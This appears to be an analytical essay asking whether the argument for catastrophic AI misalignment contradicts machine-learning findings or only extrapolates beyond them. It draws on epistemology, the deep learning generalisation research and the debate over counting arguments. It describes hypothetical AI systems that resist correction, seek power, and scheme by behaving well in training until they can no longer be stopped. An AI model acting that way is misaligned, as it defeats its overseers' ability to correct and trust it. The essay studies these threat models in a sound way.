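# Contradicting established findings versus extrapolating beyond them in claims about AI risk

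## What is claimed about misaligned AI, and why does expert opinion matter to it?

Some AI researchers and writers argue that future AI systems could be misaligned, meaning they pursue ends their developers did not intend, and that a capable enough misaligned AI could disempower or kill humanity. A common reply is that this argument conflicts with what machine-learning researchers know. This reply conflates two ways of disagreeing with a scientific field. A person can deny something researchers have measured, or forecast what will happen in conditions they have not studied. How much an outsider discounts the risk argument because experts reject it should depend partly on which of these it involves. Judging that requires knowing roughly how developers train AI models, what the risk argument is, and why expert opinion should change anyone's beliefs.

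### How developers train a model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples (the training data). Then they run gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates and makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss.

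BlueDot Impact's beginner's guide, *How Does AI Learn?*, uses house prices as an example. One home has 45 square metres of floor and costs £375,000, and another has 65 square metres and costs £550,000. A toy model with one parameter, the price per square metre, could start at £8,000. It would then predict £360,000 and £520,000. Both are too low, so gradient descent would raise the parameter. At £8,400, the predictions would be £378,000 and £546,000, each within £4,000 of the true price.

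Language models are trained the same way, with billions of parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. The usual loss is −ln of the probability the model gave the correct word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.7 for 0.5. Manning's *How does GPT Learn?* explains that a loss has to be computable and change smoothly, so developers often train on a stand-in for what they care about. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces whole answers or actions, each receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In the best-known variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect what human raters would approve of.

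The two homes also show that more than one rule can fit the same training data. A rule that charges £200,000 plus £175,000 per bedroom fits both prices exactly. For a loft with one bedroom and 100 square metres, the floor-area rule gives £840,000 and the bedroom rule gives £375,000, and the training data does not show which is right. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs it was not trained on, and distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Applying a model trained only on ordinary flats to lofts is an example of distribution shift. In practice, the rule a network learns depends on the data, the design of the network and the training procedure, and researchers can study that by experiment.

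### The argument in four premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades, give the best-known statement of the risk in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its core comes to four premises:

1. Training selects behaviour and not motives. Many different motives would produce the same good conduct in training.
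2. In new conditions, the motives that training happened to produce come apart from the ones the developers intended.
3. A highly capable system with such motives would seek power and resources, and would resist correction.
4. Developers could not correct the error afterwards, because the first serious failure would leave nobody in a position to do so.

All four claims assume that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of task, and that people would lose a conflict with it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, describes a hypothetical nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

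In the book's online supplement, under *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers events towards certain outcomes and adapts when obstacles appear. This definition does not depend on whether the AI feels anything.

For premise 1, they use the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. In the supplement's entry on why an AI might not pursue what its training rewarded, they suggest that it might end up preferring red barns, but also smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner, any of which would get the barn painted. This is the loft problem again, and the logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how probable these other preferences are. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) draws a comparison with a colleague who brings cookies to the office. Generosity would explain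 the cookies and so would a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of malice. Similarly, the argument about AI needs a reason to think that other motives are likely, as well as showing that they would fit the behaviour.

Premise 2 is meant to do that, and its main support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, but when sperm and egg banks made hundreds of offspring possible, hardly anyone queued to donate. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of a taste for sugar and fat, which led people to eat well until they invented junk food. In both cases, the inner drive matched the outer target only while circumstances stayed roughly the same. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an organism learns in its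 lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. On their account, training should shape motives much more tightly than evolution did. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding animals for particular traits as a closer comparison. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple workable solutions first and build on them. An analogy can make premise 2 plausible but can't settle it. Of the four premises, this one is closest to what machine-learning researchers have measured.

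For premise 3, the supplement distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which serve something else. Under *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares list three deliberately silly terminal goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. Having factories and staying switched on would help with all three. MIRI adds that a change of goals would be an obstacle to the present goal, so a system that plans well would try to prevent it. The reasoning seems sound for an agent that pursues a long-range aim relentlessly, but it is unclear how relentless real systems will be. AI Impacts, a research group that has set out a similar argument in premises, treats this as a matter of degree. If goal-directedness is a continuum, someone has to specify how much of it is needed before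 there is a problem.

Premise 4 depends on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and after it, the AI could do both. Engineers can test their methods only while the AI is weak, and according to *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the results must then carry over to conditions in which no thorough test was possible. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate period, during which developers could observe and repair faults. One commenter on *The Problem*, who thinks the danger is very large, estimates that three years of near-human systems before obvious superintelligence would make an AI takeover about three times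 less likely.

People who take the conclusion seriously differ widely in how confident they are in it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless there is an aggressive policy response. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, has given figures of 10 percent over twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50 percent. Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on the problem, gave a range of 10 to 90 percent in 2023. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* defends giving "substantial probability" to the hard cases without treating them as certain. AI Impacts concludes only that the probability is "non-negligible".

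Some of this spread is to be expected, because the conclusion rests on a chain of four premises. If each premise has a probability of 97.5 percent given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 90 percent. At 70 percent each, that falls to about 24 percent, and at 50 percent each, to about 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrative (catastrophe might also arrive by some other route), but they show that a person can accept every premise as more likely than not and still think the outcome improbable. They also show that MIRI's figure leaves little room for doubt about any premise.

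### Why expert opinion should count

Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments for themselves. Under *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they treat the disagreement between researchers such as Hinton and sceptics such as Yann LeCun as a symptom of an immature field. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, had given nearly the opposite advice in a 2017 essay on epistemic modesty, the view that people should mostly base their beliefs on the balance of opinion among peers and experts, not on their own reading of the arguments. He recommends a great deal of deference, which means moving one's beliefs towards those of people better placed to know.

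In Lewis's central example, Adam and Beatrice are equally able and equally well informed. They argue at length about whether a tree is an oak, share all their reasons, and still disagree. Adam's credence, his degree of belief from 0 to 1, is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, a bystander who knows nothing about trees, has to form a view from these two numbers. He has no reason to favour either person, so Lewis has him take the midpoint, 0.6.

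Suppose that one of the two credences is exactly what the evidence warrants, and that Oliver can't tell which. If he copies Adam, he is right half the time and off by 0.4 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.08. If he chooses 0.6, he is always off by 0.2, for an average squared error of 0.04. Over many such trees, he does better by choosing 0.6 than by always siding with one of them.

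Lewis then argues that Adam and Beatrice should do what Oliver does. The 0.8 already takes into account the reasons Adam has and Oliver lacks, such as the shape of the leaves. If Adam starts from 0.6 and then moves back up because of the leaves, he counts them twice. He also can't appeal to the fact that Beatrice seems to be missing something, because he seems to her to be missing something too, and by assumption neither is the better judge.

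If people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the average of a hundred people's estimates has about a tenth of the expected error of one person's. But independence is a demanding condition. If every pair of people's errors has a correlation of 0.25, the expected error of the average never falls below half that of one person, however large the group. Researchers who learned from the same textbooks may well have correlated errors, and Lewis himself discounts agreement among people who did not reach it separately.

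Experts get more weight than peers because they have usually spent years on the subject and seen more of the evidence. Lewis compares the layman's judgement to a sundial and the specialist's to an atomic clock. Anyone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial. If Beatrice were a botanist whose judgement deserved nine times the weight of Adam's, the sensible credence would be 0.44 instead of 0.6. Lewis asks people who dismiss experts as biased how they themselves are any better. An amateur economist may share all the professionals' ideological leanings but lack their knowledge. Someone who claims to have a new argument should show it to the experts and see whether they change their minds.

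The weak point in deferring to experts is choosing them. Lewis admits that picking the right group, and judging how independent its members are, can lead a person back into the details they hoped to avoid by deferring. For questions with no experts, he suggests imagining what a crowd of reasonable people would think. He also concedes that few epistemologists accept modesty as strong as his, which is a problem for a view that recommends following specialists.

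If everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis therefore separates two kinds of credence. A person's credence "by my lights" is based on what the arguments seem to support when taken alone. Their credence "all things considered" also allows for what other people think. He recommends acting on the second and usually reporting the first, because mixing them distorts the result when people pool their opinions. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, and Beatrice has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for him. Charlie, whose own credence is 0.4, now averages the three. He gets 0.6 with Beatrice's revised figure but would have got 0.53 with her original one, because the revised figure makes him count Adam's opinion one and a half times.

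Figures for AI risk need the same care. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Hinton's estimate of more than 50 percent as his "independent personal assessment", which sounds like his view before adjusting for what other experts think. A reader might likewise find the four premises convincing and initially give the conclusion a probability of 0.8, then settle on a much lower one after allowing for the researchers who reject it.

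How far she should defer to those researchers depends on what they know that she does not. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that AI experts know a great deal about the process that produces a model and very little about what goes on inside the result. They have a stake in the debate, but the distinction is relevant here. If experiments have already shown that trained networks do not form the kind of motives people fear, she should defer almost completely. If the researchers who reject the argument are themselves guessing about systems that nobody has built, their advantage over her may be a good deal smaller. It therefore matters whether accepting the risk argument means denying what machine-learning researchers know or going beyond it.

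## What separates contradicting a finding from extrapolating beyond it?

An established finding is a result that a field has repeatedly measured or proved, and no longer disputes, under the conditions it has tested. Those conditions are the finding's regime. For a result about AI models, the regime might be networks up to a certain size, trained by one method and tested on a particular set of tasks. A claim contradicts the finding if it could be true only if tests already run in that regime had come out differently. A claim extrapolates beyond the finding if its predictions differ from the accepted ones only in a regime that nobody has studied yet.

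The practical test is to suppose that the claim is true and ask whether repeating the published experiments would then give different results. If so, the claim contradicts the finding, and the published results count directly against it. If not, the claim is consistent with all the published data, though it may still be wrong.

Many experiments on ordinary moving bodies had confirmed Newton's rule that momentum equals mass times speed before Einstein's special relativity (1905) revised it. Special relativity multiplies that product by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, this factor exceeds 1 by about five parts in ten trillion, which no instrument of the time could have detected. At 90 percent of the speed of light, it is about 2.3. Anyone who repeated the old experiments would have got the old results, so Einstein's claim extrapolated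 beyond them, even though it implied that Newton's rule was very slightly wrong for every moving body. "The same result" therefore has to mean the same within measurement error.

Many findings about AI models are frequencies, and whether a claim contradicts such a finding also depends on the number of tests. Suppose a model has passed 1,000 safety tests without a failure. The claim that it fails once in a hundred tries contradicts that record, because a model with that failure rate would pass 1,000 independent tests only about four times in 100,000. A failure rate of one in a million is consistent with the record, because such a model would nearly always pass all 1,000.

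People can also easily state a finding more broadly than the experiments allow. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological paper on psychological research with language models, recommends that researchers often limit a causal claim to the exact wording of the prompts they used. It also warns that results from GPT-4 do not automatically carry over to LLaMA or Claude, which other companies trained on different data. If the experiments used only GPT-4, someone who doubts that the result holds for Claude is not contradicting the finding, though they may seem to be if it was stated as a finding about "language models".

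Theorems also have regimes, which are defined by their assumptions. Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, for a total of 270 degrees. This does not contradict Euclid's proof. Checking whether the system in dispute meets a theorem's assumptions is therefore the equivalent of repeating an experiment.

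### Bridging assumptions and disputed explanations

Much scientific disagreement falls between these definitions. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), retells a case from toxicology. Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. Population studies have found that people with more exposure to aflatoxins get cancer more often.

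The claim that aflatoxins are harmless to rats contradicts the laboratory results. The claim that they are harmless to people conflicts with the rat experiments only under a bridging assumption, which is a premise that a regularity found in one regime also holds in another. Here, the assumption is that human bodies handle the poison as rats' bodies do. If people instead resemble mice, the laboratory results support the claim that aflatoxins are harmless to people. Two people could therefore accept all the animal results and still disagree about whether aflatoxins harm humans.

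A person could also accept the population studies but dispute the explanation, arguing that something else in the lives of exposed people causes the cancer. Repeating the studies would not refute this claim, because they would show the same correlation if it were true. The claim also isn't an extrapolation, since it concerns people alive today, and a randomised trial could settle it if giving people a suspected poison were ethical. Disputes over explanation are often the easiest to resolve, because researchers can test the rival explanations without waiting for new conditions to arise.

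When a conflict depends on a bridging assumption, it can be no stronger than that assumption. Suppose that the finding F is certain, and that F and the assumption together rule out a claim. The claim's probability is then at most one minus the assumption's probability. If there is a 90 percent chance that F's regularity carries over to the new regime, the claim has a probability of at most 10 percent. If that chance is 60 percent, the limit is 40 percent. More evidence for F within its own regime does not lower this limit unless it also makes the assumption more credible.

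Khosrowi's *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (2021) makes such assumptions part of the definition of extrapolation. The paper is about policy, where analysts measure a programme's effect in one population and want to predict it in another. On his account, analysts start from the measured effect and add assumptions about how the two populations relate, which they must support separately with background knowledge or further evidence.

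One of his examples concerns small loans to poor households, which raise welfare partly by letting people invest in durable goods. Older people tend to invest more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loans raise yearly income by £100 in younger households and £300 in older ones. If the study had equal numbers of each, the average effect would be £200. In a region where 80 percent of households are young, the forecast becomes £140. But this correction only works if younger and older households in the region respond as their counterparts in the study did, so it assumes that age is the only relevant difference between the study's population and the region's.

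Khosrowi adds that more ambitious conclusions need stronger assumptions. Predicting that the loans will have some effect in the new region requires weaker assumptions than predicting the size of that effect. The same applies to both sides of the argument about AI. A critic who says that current results make catastrophe less likely needs a weaker bridging assumption than one who says they rule it out. AI Impacts can defend a "non-negligible" risk with weaker assumptions than MIRI's leadership needs to defend a figure above 90 percent.

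Bridging assumptions are easy to miss when the same word describes both tested cases and new ones. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) notes that machine-learning researchers usually measure generalisation by splitting a dataset, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest. Scientists also expect a good model to work far outside the domain of the data used to build it. A house-price model that does well on flats it has not seen generalises in the first sense, but that doesn't show how well it will do on lofts. "Neural networks generalise well" can therefore be either an established finding about held-out data or an untested forecast about new situations.

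### Cold fusion and space travel

Gregory Lewis's essay on epistemic modesty contains a good example of each kind of claim, although he does not present them as a pair. He puts the probability that cold fusion has ever occurred at about 1 in 100,000. In 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a palladium electrode in heavy water had given off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that nuclei of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, were fusing at close to room temperature. Groups at Caltech, MIT and the Harwell laboratory in England built similar cells and found no unexplained heat. Fleischmann and Pons's claim contradicts these results, because if they had been right about what such cells do, the other groups should have found the extra heat too.

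Physicists also had an objection that depended on a bridging assumption, that fusion in a metal works like fusion in a hot gas. When deuterium nuclei fuse in a hot gas or a particle beam, about half of the reactions release a neutron. If the same were true in a cold fusion cell, one watt of fusion heat would come with nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill anyone who spent long beside the cell. Defenders of cold fusion rejected the assumption, replying that nuclei inside a metal might fuse by a different route that produces few neutrons. That reply would have deserved serious consideration if the heat had been easy to reproduce, but it doesn't explain why laboratories that looked for the heat did not find it.

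Defenders also argued that the effect appears only when the palladium has absorbed enough deuterium. People defending almost any contradicting claim can avoid refutation by adding a condition that the failed experiments did not meet. But if the claim covers only unusual cells, ordinary cells no longer provide evidence for it, and other laboratories can try to meet the new condition. When someone defends a claim as extrapolative, it is worth checking whether it was extrapolative from the start or became so only after a failed test.

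Lewis bases his low figure mostly on the strength of the scientific consensus, his impression of the cold-fusion community and the poor record of similar claims. Here, the consensus and the measurements support the same conclusion, so it doesn't matter much which he relies on.

Lewis's other example, which he takes from the engineer Eric Drexler, shows the difference. In the early debate over space travel, a person looking for experts might have turned to astronomers, many of whom thought it infeasible. Lewis notes that astronomers and rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration a spacecraft would need. The open question was whether anyone could produce that acceleration, and astronomers were not experts on that.

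The arithmetic shows where their knowledge stopped. The American news magazine Time, in an article from early in the atomic age, put the speed needed to leave the Earth at slightly more than seven miles a second, or about 11.3 kilometres. It also reported a calculation that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen. The rocket equation connects these figures:

Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

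Here Δv is the gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ is the mass without it. The ratio of the masses is about 81, and its natural logarithm is about 4.4, so the calculation implies an exhaust speed of roughly 2.6 kilometres per second. Engines that burn liquid hydrogen later reached about 4.4 kilometres per second. At that speed, the same ship needs about 1,200 tons of fuel instead of 8,000 (ignoring air resistance and the extra fuel spent fighting gravity during the climb). The required Δv came from astronomy, but the exhaust speed and mass ratio depended on engines, fuels and the weight of tanks, which were matters for engineers. An engineer could therefore expect to reach the Moon without disputing astronomers' measurements of the Earth's gravity.

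Contemporary reports mostly support Lewis's account but complicate it slightly. Time reported that the British astronomer J. G. Porter thought the idea of space travel "sound enough" but accused engineers of overlooking difficulties obvious to any stargazer, so he did think astronomy bore on the practical question. Richard Woolley, who became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956, famously called space travel "utter bilge". People often quote this as an expert's blunder about physics, but he was forecasting government spending, on which an astronomer has no special authority. According to Time's *Science* report, he added that nobody would ever put up enough money. A letter to Times Higher Education says that he compared the cost of a Moon trip to that of a major war, and that he was well aware of plans to launch small satellites.

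The enthusiasts in *Time*'s atomic-age article were also partly wrong. They correctly forecast that rockets would reach the Moon, but they thought uranium had solved their energy problem, and the rockets that went there burned chemical fuel.

### Why data do not settle a new regime

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the best-known argument that data from one regime, however plentiful, cannot by itself show what will happen in the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the argument. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first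 hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue. Since t could be any future date, and blue could be any other colour, infinitely many rival hypotheses fit the same observations.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as the reverse, blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words, "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time, since it would mean grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The definitions are symmetrical, so logic and grammar give no reason to prefer "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer it because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many earlier predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Entrenchment describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it does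 not guarantee that they choose correctly.

The argument about AI has the same structure. Suppose for simplicity that every current model has behaved well in every test. One hypothesis that fits this evidence is that trained models behave well. Another is that they behave well until they are capable enough to win a conflict with people. A sceptic could fairly say that the second looks like "grue", because it predicts a change just beyond the available data, but some hypotheses of this kind are true. For example, a person who had only measured water between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius might think it contrived to suggest that water boils at 100.

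The difference depends on whether there is some reason to expect a change at that point. The date on which someone examines an emerald has nothing to do with its colour. In the case of AI, the proposed reason is that a system with its own goals would do better by waiting to act on them until it could no longer be stopped. That reason is at least relevant, but it applies only if the system has such goals, which the earlier premises of the risk argument must establish.

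Goodman's argument also shows that a claim gains only limited support from not contradicting the data, since infinitely many claims are consistent with all the data and nearly all of them are false. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was careful about this in *AI Timelines*, which addressed when transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would be misaligned. He wrote that his claims did not contradict any particular expert consensus, but conceded in the same summary that no robust consensus supported them. Both statements can be true of any forecast about conditions nobody has studied, even an implausible one.

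Scientists do manage to extrapolate, so something must rule out some of the possible extrapolations. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest where people know least, because someone who knows almost nothing about the target will know of no differences between it and the studied case. The obvious improvement is to require evidence that the two work in the same way, but that leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that aflatoxins affect rats and people similarly, researchers seem to need to know already how aflatoxins affect people, and then they don't need to study rats to find out.

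Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several econometric strategies fall into this circle. They require so much information about the target population that an analyst who had it could work out the effect there directly, without the original experiment.

Steel's proposed way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect in the studied case, then compare only those steps at which an important difference is likely and which they can also observe in the target. For aflatoxins, an important step is how the body breaks down the poison. The first phase of this runs similarly in mice, rats and people. In the second phase, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, and rats and people do not. Researchers also found that a product of the poison binds to DNA in the liver cells of living rats and leads to a characteristic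 mutation, which they could look for in human cells in a dish. On these grounds, they judged the rat to be a better guide to people than the mouse, without having to poison anybody. The human cells carried even more of the damaged DNA than the rats' cells did, so the effect in rats may understate the effect in people. (Trott notes that comparing cells in a dish with cells in a living animal could account for some of that difference.)

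This does escape the circle, but it relied on having human cells to study. Researchers can't sample an AI system that does not exist, but they can compare existing models of increasing size and check whether the same internal processes appear in each. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes such a comparison across Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. Particular circuits, which are groups of a network's components that together perform some task, developed along fairly similar paths across the different sizes. Such results make it more reasonable to extrapolate from one Pythia model to another. They can also support extrapolating modestly beyond the largest model studied, but this support weakens as the difference in size grows or as developers change their training methods.

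### Is the line clean enough to use?

A serious objection to distinguishing the two at all is that every forecast about new conditions rests on a theory of how things work now, whose consequences people can already test. The forecast that AI systems will be misaligned rests on a view of how current training affects networks. If that view is false, calling the forecast "extrapolative" shields it from evidence that should count against it.

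The objection is right about theories, so it is best to apply the distinction to single statements instead. A forecast usually combines a statement about a present mechanism with an assumption that the mechanism will still operate under new conditions. Applying the repeat-the-experiment test to each statement separately will sometimes show that a forecast that extrapolates beyond the findings also relies on a claim that contradicts them. If the statement about the mechanism is wrong, the forecast loses the support it drew from that mechanism, though it may still come true for some other reason, as the forecast of Moon travel did.

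This still leaves cases in which the theory behind a forecast fits current results, but not very well. Probabilities can express how well it fits. Suppose the theory gave an experimental result a 60 percent chance and its rival gave the same result a 90 percent chance. When the result comes in, the odds on the theory should fall by a third, so someone who started at 50 percent should move to 40. After five independent results like that, they should be at about 12 percent. None of the five results contradicts the theory, but together they count against it nearly as much as a contradiction would.

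Contradiction and pure extrapolation are two ends of a scale. A claim contradicts a finding if the observed results would have been very unlikely were the claim true. It is purely extrapolative if the results were exactly as likely under it as under its rivals, so they do not change its odds. Most interesting claims fall somewhere between, and placing them requires the theory's supporters to commit to probabilities before the experiment. If they give a figure only afterwards, they can choose one that matches whatever happened. The line is blurred, but it still separates cold fusion, which contradicts established findings, from space travel, which extrapolated beyond them. For claims in the middle, the question is how likely the observed results would be if the claim were true.

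### Sorting the four premises

Each premise of the risk argument has to be classified separately. Premise 1, that training selects behaviour and not motives, concerns current methods. Its supporters accept that trained models mostly behave well but disagree with critics about why, so the premise as usually stated disputes an explanation. A stronger version would hold that training is equally likely to produce any rule that fits the training data. That version contradicts established findings, because networks trained this way would do no better than chance on held-out data, and real networks do far better.

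Premise 2 says that motives which produce the same behaviour in familiar conditions can produce different behaviour in new ones. It is an extrapolation when applied to future systems, but researchers can test part of the theory behind it today by putting current models in unfamiliar situations. The finding that networks generalise well counts against the forecast only if we assume that success on held-out data carries over to much larger changes in conditions.

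Premise 3 is a conditional claim about what a highly capable system would do if it had the wrong motives. A well-behaved current model would be a counterexample only if it were highly capable and had such motives, and critics generally deny that it has them. Their evidence from current behaviour is therefore a better argument against premises 1 and 2. Applying it to premise 3 requires an assumption about how behaviour changes as capability grows.

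Premise 4 is about a first failure too serious to repair, which by its nature has no experimental record. Critics can cite developers' long history of repairing smaller faults, but they must assume that the larger failure would also leave time for repair. The table adds the background assumption about superintelligence because some critics think mathematical theorems rule it out.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Finding that critics cite against it | Bridging assumption the objection needs |
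|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training selects behaviour and not motives | Accepts the data, disputes the explanation; contradicting in its strongest version | Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, and networks favour rules that work on held-out data | None for current models; for future ones, that training shapes them in the same way |
| 2. In new conditions, motives come apart from the intended ones | Extrapolative, though partly testable on current models | Trained networks generalise well | Success on held-out data carries over to very different situations |
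| 3. A highly capable system with such motives would seek power and resist correction | Extrapolative and conditional | Current models mostly follow instructions and accept correction | Systems with the wrong motives would keep behaving this way as they became more capable |
| 4. Developers could not correct the error afterwards | Extrapolative | Developers have repeatedly found and repaired faults in released models | The first serious failure of a far more capable system would also leave time for repair |
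| Background: companies will build superintelligence, and people would lose a conflict with it | Extrapolative | Theorems limit what any learning system or computer can do | The feared systems would meet the theorems' assumptions, and the danger requires something the theorems forbid |

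## Does the fear of misaligned goals contradict what is known about how neural networks generalise?

The generalisation objection comes closest of those in the table to showing that the fear of misaligned goals directly conflicts with measurements, because networks usually do well on data held back from training.

### Networks that could memorise but generalise anyway

Before deep learning, statisticians usually advised against models with more parameters than data points. Such a model can fit every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, and then fail on new data, which is called overfitting. Statistical learning theory supported this advice with a theorem about capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any data. If the capacity is low enough for the amount of data, a model's error on the training set will probably be close to its error on new data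 from the same source.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether low capacity could explain the success of image classifiers. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted all 50,000 random labels. It then got 9.78 percent of the test images right, where guessing gives 10 percent. With the true labels and the same settings, it again reached 100 percent in training but got 85.75 percent of the test images right. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels.

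Low capacity can't explain the good result, because the network and the training procedure were the same in both runs. Standard precautions against overfitting can't explain it either, since they raised Inception's test score only to about 89 percent. A simpler network of similar size also fitted the true labels perfectly, yet it got only 52 percent of the test images right. Success in training therefore didn't determine how well a network would do on test images, which depended partly on its design.

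Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, then trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error first fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 adjustable features, where the model was just large enough to fit every image and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. This pattern is known as double descent. A small neural network trained on 4,000 images had its peak at around 40,000 parameters, or one for each pairing of an image with one of the ten digit classes.

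Belkin and colleagues proposed that a model with barely enough parameters to fit the data can do so only with an irregular curve, while a larger model can fit the same data more smoothly. In a demonstration with ten data points, a scaled measure of the size of the fitted curve's coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), a blog post on later experiments, gives a similar example in which a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through all the training points and still stays close to the true curve.

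Those later experiments used networks closer to the ones used in practice. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, with 15 percent of the training labels deliberately wrong. Test error peaked at the width that could just fit the training data. They explain the peak using "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak comes when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective complexity, so it can move a large model past the peak. Extra data can move a model back to the peak, and some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. Wrong labels made the peak sharper, and with clean labels it often flattened into a plateau.

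More recent work has made double descent look less mysterious and less general. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in linear models and traces it back to three decades before Belkin's paper. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the effect is not expected when developers stop training early, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Large networks that could memorise their training data usually do well on new data of the same kind. No one in the field disputes this broader finding, and it doesn't depend on double descent.

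Researchers still disagree about the reason. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the most popular explanation, that training prefers the simplest of the models that fit. For linear models, researchers have proved that gradient descent picks the solution with the smallest coefficients. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to good performance on new data. The older theorem concerns whole classes of models. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, and a short description can be misleading. The curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but as a class they have infinite capacity.

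They also point out that the old theorem still holds. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a model can do well without such a guarantee. The warning against large models went beyond the theorem to conditions that few people had tested, where it turned out to be wrong. This is a modest precedent for dissenting from experts about untested conditions, although in this case machine-learning researchers overturned the expectation themselves by running the experiments.

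### The counting argument and its parody

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked whether training could produce schemers, models that behave well in training or testing so that they can pursue other goals later. One argument he examined is based on counting. The goal developers intend for a model is fairly specific, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. Among the models that score well, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the barn-painting AI relies on similar reasoning.

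Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their parody runs as follows. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set, so there are more overfitting networks and training will probably produce one. That conclusion is false, so an argument of this form can't be trusted.

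Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems, using numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has about 430 million digits, and a function picked at random from this set would get only about 5,000 of the other problems right. Yet actual networks do learn to solve problems they have not seen. Wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, although they can represent more of the functions that fit the training problems but fail on the rest.

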